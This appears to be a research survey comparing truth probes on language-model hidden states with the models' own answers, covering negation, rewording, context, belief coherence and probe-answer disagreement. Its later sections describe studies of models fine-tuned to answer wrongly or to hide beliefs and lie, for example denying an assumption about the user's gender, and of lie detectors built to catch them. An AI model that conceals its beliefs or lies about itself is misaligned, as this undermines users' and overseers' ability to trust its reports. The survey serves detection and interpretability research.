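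By contrast, probes trained on affirmative statements did worst on negated statements in early layers. A middle layer may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody seems to have tested both kinds of negation layer by layer on the same model.

The researchers also repaired the probe at the last layer by removing from it the few directions along which hidden states for the same text differed under different instructions. Its AUROC with the negated question rose from 0.650 to 0.802, close to that of a probe trained on that question.

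The repair uses no truth labels, but it uses examples of negation. It compares instructions that include plain and negated questions from the entailment and safety tasks. When it used only the differences between answer formats, such as "Yes/No" and "A/B", the AUROC reached 0.733. Much of the repaired probe's stability under negation therefore comes from the pairs of plain and negated questions, and comparing it with answers the model gave without such examples would favour the probe.

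### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test of whether the probe is more consistent would have to meet at least these conditions:

- Statements. Both readouts judge the same claims and the same negations, ideally in the same prompt. Half of the affirmative claims are false, so that "not" does not predict the verdict.
- Labelled data. If the probe learns from labelled examples, the answer gets the same ones, either as worked examples in the prompt or to fit a threshold.
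- Thresholds. Each readout gets one threshold, fitted on claims outside the test. Separate corrections for affirmative and negated statements, like the normalisation in CCS, are fine only if both readouts get them. Averaging within pairs is out.
- Accuracy. The comparison takes account of errors, because they limit how often a readout can contradict itself.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because researchers can't set a readout's accuracy. They could instead compare how errors are distributed across claims and their negations, as with the two invented probes in the previous section. If the probe tends to be wrong about both a claim and its negation, while the model's answers tend to be wrong about only one, the probe is more consistent in a way that its accuracy doesn't explain.

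A limited literature search in October 2026 found no study that scores the same negation pairs by probe and by answer under all these conditions, though one may exist. Villuri and colleagues come closest on thresholds and labelled data, but they report accuracy and AUROC rather than contradictions. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* uses the same inputs for both readouts, but it negates the question and compares the readouts by AUROC. Li and colleagues count contradictions carefully, but only in answers. Bao and colleagues keep the facts the same across affirmative and negated statements, but they test only probes.

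Villuri and colleagues' experiment could supply much of the missing comparison without new runs, if the scores for individual conclusions survive. Someone would only need to match each valid conclusion with its negation, then count how many pairs get the same verdict on both statements and how many get the wrong verdict on both. They would do this for the probe and for the margin with its fitted threshold.

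## Do probe readings and answers survive rewording and added context?

Rewording a statement or adding sentences before it can change both the probe's reading and the model's answer, even when the added sentences are unrelated to the statement. When researchers applied the same rewordings to both, the probe was more stable on some models and the answer was more stable on others.

Researchers first studied this question in models' answers. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Diab and colleagues used paraphrase consistency as one test of belief, reasoning that a model that believes something should give the same answer when the question is reworded. They concluded that the small models of the time had only limited belief-like qualities. They didn't compare the answers with truth probes.

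### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller and colleagues made that comparison in 2025. They tested ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, applying a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) to each. P(True) compares the probabilities of the two answer options. The statements came from four datasets. True-False contains simple factual sentences, MMLU and OpenBookQA contain exam and school science questions, and TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions.

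They then altered the statements without changing their meaning. They inserted one to five typos, added stray punctuation, reordered clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or machine-translated the text into French or Spanish. They also negated statements, which does change the meaning.

To put these changes on one scale, they measured how unexpected each altered text was to the model. Perplexity does this by averaging over the N tokens u₁, …, u_N of a text:

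PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)).

A text whose every token has a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. For each model, dataset and readout, Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. The slope of this line shows how fast the readout loses its ability to separate true from false as the text becomes stranger. These are the slopes for two Llama models, where a more negative number means a faster loss:

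| Dataset | 8B, linear probe | 8B, non-linear probe | 8B, P(True) | 70B, linear probe | 70B, non-linear probe | 70B, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 | −2.14 | −2.22 | −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −1.42 | −1.77 | −0.73 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 | −3.35 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

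On the 8B model, P(True) degraded faster than both probes on three of the four datasets, though by less than two standard errors each time. On the 70B model, P(True) degraded more slowly than both probes on all four datasets, and the gap was large on True-False and MMLU.

The comparison remains inconclusive when the other models are included. Across all ten models and four datasets, P(True) had the better slope in 23 cases and the non-linear probe in 17. Four of the 23 come from the smallest Llama, which Haller and colleagues leave out of their comparison of model sizes because its initial AUROC was only 0.59. An AUROC that starts near chance has little room to fall. The linear probe's slopes on the two Gemma models need similar caution. Seven of the eight are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which could mean either that the probe was perfectly robust or that it never learned anything.

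The slopes are safer for comparing readouts on one model than for comparing models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't fall below −1, so the scale isn't entirely clear. Each model also has its own perplexities, so if the same typos raise a large model's perplexity less, the same loss of AUROC can produce a steeper slope. The 70B model's slope of −5.30 is therefore not enough to conclude that its knowledge is the most fragile.

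The probes also had an advantage over P(True) because Haller and colleagues retrained them for each kind of change. The probe for Yoda-style sentences, for example, had learned from other Yoda-style sentences. A probe trained only on clean text and then applied to altered text would lack this advantage and could do worse than these results suggest.

The probes were trained on correctly labeled negated statements, while P(True) had only its six worked examples. This difference matters most for negation, which noticeably lowered the AUROC of P(True) but not that of the probes.

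Unlike the other changes, translation lowered the non-linear probe's AUROC more than perplexity would predict. It barely raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the drop. Some of it might come from translation errors, which can make a true statement false.

The problem persists even when the model knows the answer. Haller and colleagues repeated the test on the MMLU questions that the 8B model answered correctly in a standard exam format. AUROC was higher on these questions, but it fell about as fast as on the full set. The slope was −0.67 for both the non-linear probe and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59, respectively, on all questions.

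None of these changes is an ordinary paraphrase, such as replacing "Vienna lies on the Danube" with "The Danube runs through Vienna". Haller and colleagues considered natural paraphrases but found it hard to generate them automatically while keeping the meaning and making the text unusual enough. Their results apply more to damaged and unusual text than to everyday rewording. Imel and Qi provide some evidence on ordinary paraphrases, but only for answers. In the small models they tested, paraphrasing changed the reported probabilities much less than negation did.

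### How many verdicts flip?

AUROC measures how well a readout separates two groups of statements. A paraphrase test asks whether each statement keeps its verdict, and the two can come apart completely. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Claim | In fact | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper conducts electricity | true | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Vienna lies on the Danube | true | 0.4 | 0.9 |
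| Spiders are insects | false | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Mercury is larger than Mars | false | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The AUROC is 0.75 both before and after, because a true statement outranks a false one in three of the four possible comparisons. Accuracy also stays at 50%, even though every verdict flips. A flat line in Haller and colleagues' plots is thus compatible with any number of flips when the AUROC is well below 1. CCS's steadier accuracy across prompts doesn't rule out flips either.

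A falling AUROC does tell us something about flips. Suppose a readout judged every original statement correctly, half of the statements are true, and rewording lowers its AUROC to A. Let a be the share of true statements that it now rejects and b the share of false statements that it now accepts. Every true statement it accepts still outranks every false one it rejects, so

A ≥ (1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ 1 − a − b.

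So a + b ≥ 1 − A. Since each group makes up half of the statements, the share of verdicts that flipped is (a + b)/2, which is at least (1 − A)/2. If A falls from 1 to 0.80, at least 10% of the verdicts flipped, wherever the threshold is.

There is no equally useful upper limit. If rewording pushes all the scores to one side of the threshold but keeps their order, the AUROC stays at 1 and half the verdicts flip. This could easily happen to P(True), which has a fixed threshold of 0.5, because the wording of a question can greatly shift a model's preference for one answer word. The same can happen to a probe if nobody refits its threshold.

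A direct test of paraphrase consistency would use a fixed probe and threshold, give the probe and the model the same pairs of paraphrases, and count how often the probe's reading and the model's answer each flip within a pair. Haller and colleagues' data could supply part of this comparison for their altered statements, but only with probes trained once on the original text.

### Training on many datasets

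Wording also changes when a probe is tested on another dataset, which has its own topics and format. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared probes with the models' own evaluations of answers. Probes trained on a single dataset did better than self-evaluation on that dataset but worse on others.

They then trained one linear probe on more than 40 datasets, which improved its performance on new data. The variety of the datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each.

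The likely reason is the same one that explained why adding negations helped. In a single dataset, many features can predict the label, such as an answer's length or how familiar it sounds. Adding examples from the same source doesn't break these correlations, but adding another dataset might, because the longer answer may be wrong there. With enough varied datasets, few features other than correctness predict the label in all of them.

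Liu, Chen and colleagues took their result as support for the idea that a model separates correct from incorrect statements along one direction across many tasks. But the result measures accuracy and doesn't show whether the probe classifies two phrasings of one claim the same way. Training on dozens of labelled datasets also gives the probe an advantage over a model answering without examples.

### What happens when a premise comes first

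The statements so far stood alone, but in conversation and in documents a statement usually follows other sentences, only some of which should change whether it is judged true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probe readings reflect this difference.

Schouten and colleagues used two datasets. SNLI consists of descriptions of pictures that the model can't see, and EntailmentBank consists of school science questions with facts that support the right answer. In an SNLI example, the premise is "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis is "The children are wet." The prompt calls the premise either correct or incorrect. The hypothesis also has two versions, one ending in "correct" and one in "incorrect", and they averaged the probe's outputs on the two, as CCS does. Averaging makes the probe consistent between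 "correct" and "incorrect", but it doesn't determine how the probe reacts to context.

Everything is measured against the premise effect, the difference between the probability of the hypothesis after an affirmed premise and its probability alone. Suppose a readout gives "The children are wet" a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.80 after the premise, so the effect is 0.30. There are five ways to go wrong:

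- The premise can push the wrong way. If it lowered the probability to 0.45 although it supports the hypothesis, the error would be 0.05.
- Gibberish in place of the premise should change nothing. If it raises the probability to 0.55, the error is 0.05/0.30 = 0.17.
- An unrelated premise should change nothing either. If it raises the probability to 0.65, the error is 0.15/0.30 = 0.50.
- When the prompt calls the premise incorrect, a readout that trusts the prompt should not become more confident in the hypothesis than it was without any premise. If the probability is 0.60, the error is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33.
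- A readout that relies on the model's own view of the premise should ignore whether the prompt calls it correct or incorrect. With 0.60 in one case and 0.80 in the other, the error is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67.

The last two errors can't both be zero, because they come from opposite policies. Someone who reads "Fog is made of water droplets" alongside a note saying this is incorrect can either trust the note or stick to what they know. The balance between the two errors indicates which policy a readout is closer to.

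Schouten and colleagues also scored the models' answers, using the probabilities of the words "correct" and "incorrect" rescaled to sum to one. This table compares these answers with a logistic regression probe at its most accurate layer. Each cell gives the error for gibberish, then for an unrelated premise.

| Model and dataset | Answer | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
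|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, EntailmentBank | 0.96 / 0.90 | 1.04 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B, SNLI | 1.18 / 1.41 | 0.99 / 1.11 | 0.57 / 0.72 |
| Llama-2-13B, EntailmentBank | 1.38 / 1.18 | 1.80 / 1.45 | 0.54 / 0.48 |
| Llama-2-13B, SNLI | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.73 |

An error of 1 means that irrelevant text moved the readout as far as the real premise did. The model's answers and the probes trained without premises often had errors near 1, and neither was consistently better. Probes trained with premises had lower errors than the answers in every row.

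Part of that advantage comes from the probe's larger denominator. On EntailmentBank with the 7B model, a supporting premise raised the average answer from 0.50 to 0.61, and it raised the average reading of the probe trained with premises from 0.50 to 0.92. If the errors applied to these averages, gibberish would move the answer by about 0.1 and the probe by about 0.2. This estimate is rough because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. Still, the probe may be more selective about context yet move further when the context is irrelevant.

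The probe also learned from labelled examples in which the premises were relevant to the hypothesis, while the model answered without any such examples. The comparison therefore does not meet the condition that both readouts get the same labelled data.

### When the prompt denies the premise

The results for denied premises are odd. The next table shows the average probability of hypotheses that the premise supports. The probe is again the logistic regression trained with premises.

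| Model and dataset | Readout | No premise | Premise affirmed | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, EntailmentBank | answer | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| | probe | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, SNLI | answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | probe | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B, EntailmentBank | answer | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| | probe | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B, SNLI | answer | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
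| | probe | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

On SNLI, the model's only information about the picture comes from the prompt, so it has no basis for rejecting the prompt's claim that a description is incorrect. A description labeled incorrect should therefore lend the hypothesis no support, but about four fifths of the support remained in the probe's readings and nearly all of it in the model's answers.

On EntailmentBank, the premises are general facts that the model may well have learned in training, so it would make sense for their support to persist despite the denial, but the probe lost most of it. If the models had been balancing learned facts against the prompt, one would expect the opposite pattern. A simpler explanation for SNLI is that describing children in water makes "The children are wet" look right even if the next words retract the description. Schouten and colleagues didn't test this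 explanation.

In the later layers of OLMo-7B, whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise affected probes on the instruction-tuned version more than probes on the base version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the errors may differ in size in current models.

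### Changing the premise inside the model

A probe's reading might change with context only because its direction reflects the result of a process elsewhere in the model. To test whether the model uses the direction itself, Schouten and colleagues changed the hidden states of the premises and measured the effect on the hypothesis.

One experiment used Llama-2-13B and the EntailmentBank questions. In layers 8 to 14, it shifted the hidden states over the word "correct" after each premise, and over the full stop that follows, towards "false" along the probe's direction. The shift was as long as the distance between the average true and the average false statement. The experiment left the hypothesis unchanged and read its probability along the same direction.

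Hypotheses that the premises supported became less probable, and hypotheses that the premises contradicted became more probable. This is what should happen if the model now treats the premises as less true. If the shift had simply leaked from the premise into the later tokens, it would instead have pushed both kinds of hypothesis towards "false".

The effect was modest. The largest change was a fall of about 10 percentage points for supported hypotheses, whereas leaving out the premises lowered the difference-of-means probe's reading by 22 to 36 points, depending on its training. The direction therefore seems to carry some of the premises' influence, and other parts of the hidden states probably carry the rest. The logistic regression probe was more accurate than the difference-of-means probe but gave a smaller effect, so the direction that classifies best isn't necessarily the one the model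 relies on most.

This is better evidence than a correlation would be that the probe detects something the model uses when it combines sentences. But the experiment measured the effect on the probe's reading of the hypothesis, not on the model's answer.

### A probe for "Given x, P"

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad tested the effect of added context on a much larger scale. They used 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

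Their probe classifies statements as true, false or neither. To train the "neither" class, they used statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They count a statement as a belief of the model if the probe's most probable class is "true", and as a non-disbelief if that class is "true" or "neither".

A second probe of the same kind scores sentences of the form "Given x, P." For each belief P, x ranges over all the model's other non-disbeliefs, for a total of about 700,000 to a million pairs per model and domain. The stability of P is the share of these x for which the second probe's probability of "true" is above the lowest probability of "true" that the first probe gave to any belief.

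Across models, the median average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines. Most of the added statements have no bearing on P, such as "Oslo is in Norway" when P is "Surat is in India". A stability of 0.88 means that roughly one added statement in eight, usually an irrelevant one, was enough to push a typical city belief below the threshold. This resembles the error for unrelated premises in Schouten and colleagues' test.

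The figure also depends on the method. The threshold comes from one probe and the conditional probabilities from another, so a difference between the two probes can look like an unstable belief. When Dies and colleagues instead probed the sentence "x and P" and calculated the conditional probability from that reading, stability moved close to 1. The two methods gave broadly similar rankings of beliefs, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the stability values themselves.

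### Nearly coherent, almost never exactly

Dies and colleagues then checked whether the probabilities fit together. They used a logic in which "Given x, P" has the same truth value as P when x is true or neither, and is neither when x is false. Write T, F and N for the probabilities of the three classes and C for the conditional. The readings for P, x and C are coherent if a single probability distribution over the nine combinations of classes could have produced them. This holds exactly when

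T(C) ≤ T(P), F(C) ≤ F(P), F(x) ≤ N(C) and N(C) ≤ N(P) + F(x).

The first condition, for example, holds because the conditional can be true only when P is true. In every model and domain, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four conditions. Dies and colleagues therefore also measured the smallest root-mean-square change that would make the nine probabilities coherent. The median change was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

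These numbers are small partly because they average over nine probabilities. For example, the distance is 0.062 if two of the nine have to change by 0.13 each and the others don't have to change. For cities, the same calculation gives a change of 0.03 each.

It is also easy to come close to coherence without taking any account of the context. Suppose the second probe ignores x and simply repeats the reading for P:

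| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| x | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Given x, P | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The third condition fails because F(x) is 0.03 and N(C) is 0.01. But changing the last row to 0.96, 0.01 and 0.03 satisfies all four conditions, so the distance is below 0.01, which is smaller than the median in any of the three domains. The distance is this small because every x is a non-disbelief, and under the logic, the conditional should then have the truth value of P. As long as the first probe gives x little chance of being false, repeating P is nearly right. This invented probe would also give a stability of exactly 1 to every belief above the threshold. A belief exactly at the threshold would get 0, because the conditional probability has to be strictly higher than the threshold.

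The example also makes the low rate of exact coherence less alarming. With these readings for P and x, exact coherence requires N(C) to lie between 0.03 and 0.04, and two separately trained probes would rarely agree that closely.

### Did the labels supply the coherence?

As with the negation pairs, much of this consistency probably comes from the training labels. Dies and colleagues labelled each training sentence "Given x, P" by looking up the true classes of x and P and applying the rule above, and they used the same facts to label single statements. If both probes predicted their labels perfectly and with full confidence, all four conditions would hold and every distance would be zero.

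The labels can't fully explain the results. Dies and colleagues kept the cities, medicines and words in the test set out of training, so the hidden states must contain information that lets both probes generalise to new ones. The distance from coherence depends on the probe as well as the model. A difference-of-means probe, adapted to three classes, was further from coherence than Dies and colleagues' main probe on the same models. They point out that the difference-of-means method isn't designed to give calibrated probabilities.

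The first probe's mistakes would be more informative. If it wrongly classifies "Spiders are insects" as true, the second probe must classify "Given that copper conducts electricity, spiders are insects" as true to be coherent with it. But the training labels push the second probe towards classifying the conditional as false, since it is in fact false. Low distances in such cases would be evidence of coherence that didn't come from the labels. A median over all pairs can't show this, because most of the first probe's classifications are correct.

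Some evidence suggests that stability captures more than the strength of single verdicts. For a typical model, the probability of P alone explained 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the domain. Models also tended to agree on which beliefs were unexpectedly stable or fragile, with median rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement could come from using the same statements and probing method across models.

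They also tested whether the stability of a belief is related to the stability of the model's answers. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its reply three times with messages such as "Are you sure about that?" On average, the less stable belief showed larger swings in answer probability in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one, so the link is weak. Swings in either direction count, so a larger swing doesn't mean that the model abandoned its answer.

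Dies and colleagues didn't apply the coherence test to the answers in their main analysis, so we can't conclude from the distances that probes are more coherent than answers. To test the answers, one could ask the model to classify P, x and "Given x, P" as true, false or neither, then calculate the distance in the same way from the probabilities of the three options. For a fair comparison, the prompt would need worked examples labelled by the same rule, because few people would guess that a conditional with a false first part counts as neither true nor false.

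## What does it mean when the probe and the answer disagree?

When a probe and an answer disagree, the model may hold a belief it doesn't state, but simpler explanations probably cover most cases. The evidence for an unstated belief is strongest when researchers have made a model answer falsely and it still answers correctly in other contexts. Even then, many probes track something other than truth, such as whether a reply follows the model's instructions.

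### Five explanations

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether spiders are insects, while a probe labels "Spiders are insects" false. This disagreement has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be right.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model holds a belief it doesn't state | Both readouts are confident. In other contexts the model answers "no" or reasons as if spiders weren't insects. |
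| The readouts differ in calibration | At least one readout is close to 0.5, and recalibrating it removes most disagreements. |
| The readouts draw on different information | Each is right on questions that the other gets wrong, so combining them raises accuracy. |
| The probe tracks something other than truth | The probe's verdict reverses when that property and truth come apart. |
| The probe is wrong | The facts often favour the answer, and probes trained on other data give different verdicts. |

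A difference in confidence alone can't produce opposite verdicts. If the logit margin is 3, the model gives "yes" a probability of σ(3) = 0.95. A less confident readout might divide the margin by 5, which gives σ(0.6) = 0.65, still a "yes". The verdict can change only if the margin is shifted, as with the threshold offset that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to everything.

Probe errors can account for most disagreements even when the probe is accurate. Suppose a model believes its answers to 980 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the probe misreads the model's belief 5% of the time. The probe then disagrees with 49 sincere answers (5% of 980) and 19 insincere ones (95% of 20), so only 28% of the disagreements reveal an unstated belief. If an experimenter gets the model to answer half of the questions against its belief, 95% of the disagreements reveal one.

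### Liu and colleagues' three kinds of disagreement

Researchers first studied these disagreements in much weaker models. By 2023, several studies had found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' answers, and some researchers compared this to deception, as if the models knew the truth but said something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that description fit two early open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

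They used three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions taken from search queries, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains true and false claims written by crowd workers. For each SciQ question, they kept the right answer and one wrong one. They took the model's answer to be whichever of two options it assigned a higher probability, and compared it with the prediction of a logistic regression probe on the final hidden state of the last layer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

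| Dataset and model | Answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe won all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. But an average doesn't show what happens on single questions, so Liu and colleagues also looked at how confident each readout was. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

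- In confabulation, the answer is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the answer is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything.
- In heterogeneity, the two readouts do well on different questions. The probe may be confidently right where the answer is unsure, and the reverse may hold elsewhere.

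Only the disagreements classed as "deception" resemble an unstated belief, and they were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. On both datasets, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. In most disagreements, at least one of the two was unsure. The probes were well calibrated, while the answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

CREAK was the exception, with many cases of "deception" but also many confident probe errors. Answers on CREAK were only 50% to 51% accurate, about what a model would score by giving every claim the same verdict if half the claims are true. A threshold offset could therefore have produced many of the confidently wrong answers. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought a better one would probably change the CREAK results substantially.

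The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers became 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK. On BoolQ, the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate. Much of the probes' advantage may therefore come from their training on labelled examples.

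To combine the readouts, Liu and colleagues took a weighted average,

p = λ·p_probe + (1 − λ)·p_answer,

and chose λ using 500 separate examples. This beat the probe alone in four of the six cases. On SciQ, it added 0.9 points for GPT-2 XL and 1.9 for GPT-J, between a third and a half of the probe's own lead over the answer. If the probe had recovered everything the model knew, adding the answers back shouldn't have helped. The gain suggests that the readouts draw on partly different information, though averaging two noisy measurements of the same thing can also raise accuracy.

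### Hidden knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue that newer models do hold factual knowledge that their outputs don't express. They start from a definition. For a question q, take every pair of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã. A scoring method S then measures the knowledge

K = share of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã).

An external method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method.

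Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the reference answer if it wasn't among them, and had a language model mark the sampled answers as right or wrong. The internal method scored each candidate answer with a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. The external methods scored it by the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

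The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. If the average weights the three models equally, Mistral's lead was about 49%.

Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how the measure works. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW also makes an engine with the same name.

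| Candidate answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. But its highest score is below 0.5, so with the usual threshold it would reject every candidate, including "Volvo Buses". Like AUROC, K measures only the ranking, so a model can have perfect knowledge by this measure even when the probe's verdicts are unsure or wrong.

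For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't generated it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. One reason for caution is that recognising an answer is a different task from producing it. The probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after it is given an answer such as "Volvo Buses", and those words may bring up information that the question alone didn't.

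P(True) is the fairer comparison because, like the probe, it judges a supplied answer, and it was the best external method every time. It is also why Llama's gap is small. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the experiment includes only three. The probe also learned from labelled answers to other questions, so giving P(True) worked examples in the prompt might close more of the gap.

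The probe was less effective at choosing a single answer. On average, the models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one that the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. The samples included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe ranked a wrong answer first in almost half of the cases where a right one was available.

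These results show that the hidden states contain usable information that the outputs don't fully express. The model may believe one thing and say another, but the results fit at least as well with the probe and the answer drawing on different information.

### Would another model's hidden states do as well?

A probe can predict whether an answer is right without detecting anything specific to the model that gave it. If a question is easy for most models, a probe might be able to detect that from any model's representation of the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by trying to predict one model's correctness from another model's hidden states.

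The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered, and predicted whether its answer would be right. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict this better than probes on the hidden states of the best other model.

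This doesn't prove that models lack private information about their own success, because different models tend to succeed on the same questions. Their outcomes matched on about 80% of the factual questions. Suppose two models' outcomes match on 80 of 100 questions. A probe that perfectly predicts the second model's success would also predict the first model's success correctly on 80 questions, without any information about the first model.

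Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own hidden states now had a significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. When they added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another source of hidden states, the original three models led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, and the lead was no longer always significant. They found no advantage in maths.

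The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has recalled a fact. But part of the advantage may come from the selection. In the example above, the probe that detects the other model's success would be wrong on all 20 remaining questions, so relying on such a signal lowers a probe's score on the test. The result still suggests that some model-specific information exists, but it's weaker evidence that every model has it.

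Gekhman and colleagues' probes rank finished answers instead of predicting success from the question, so this study doesn't refute their finding. It does suggest a control, which is to score Gemma's candidate answers with a probe on Llama's hidden states and see whether K falls. If K didn't fall, both models might know the facts, but the probe's success would no longer be evidence about Gemma in particular.

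### Models trained to answer wrongly

The evidence is easier to interpret when researchers know what the model can answer and have changed what it says. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained 96 such models from eight language models and 12 datasets.

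They then trained probes on prompts with "Alice" and tested them on prompts with "Bob". In the training prompts, the model's answer and the truth coincide, so a probe could have learned to detect either. The "Bob" prompts separate the two, and probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth. To measure how well they did so, Mallen and colleagues used

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

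The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers with "Alice", and the floor from one trained on the wrong answers with "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the training questions were easy and the test questions hard, its AUROC was 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

In the addition task, the model may have to work out the true sum to give the wrong answer, so the truth could be a by-product. This doesn't explain the results for textual inference, where the "Bob" version answers according to whether a sentence contains a word such as "not". It could do that without working out whether one sentence follows from another, yet the best method still recovered 86% of the gap on hard questions. This is good evidence that the model still represents the right answer while giving another.

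The probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. A researcher who read only a late layer might see no disagreement and conclude that the model believed its wrong answers. CCS rarely followed the output, but it was less accurate. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on easy questions with "Alice" and only 15% when trained on all questions.

### Models trained to hide what they believe

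The quirky models give wrong answers to questions about the world. A model could also deny something about itself, such as what it assumes about the user. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on models that do this. These detectors estimate whether the model's last reply was a lie, rather than whether a statement is true. The researchers count a reply as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it is false.

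This requires knowing what the model believes. The researchers surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal. So the researchers trained their own 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. All 13 write out their reasoning before they reply, and the researchers kept only replies whose reasoning showed the belief.

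One type of model assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, the model uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". To check whether such beliefs extended beyond the training examples, the researchers tried other tasks where gender matters. The models that hid a gender assumption acted on it in 60% of these tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when based on Qwen 3.6.

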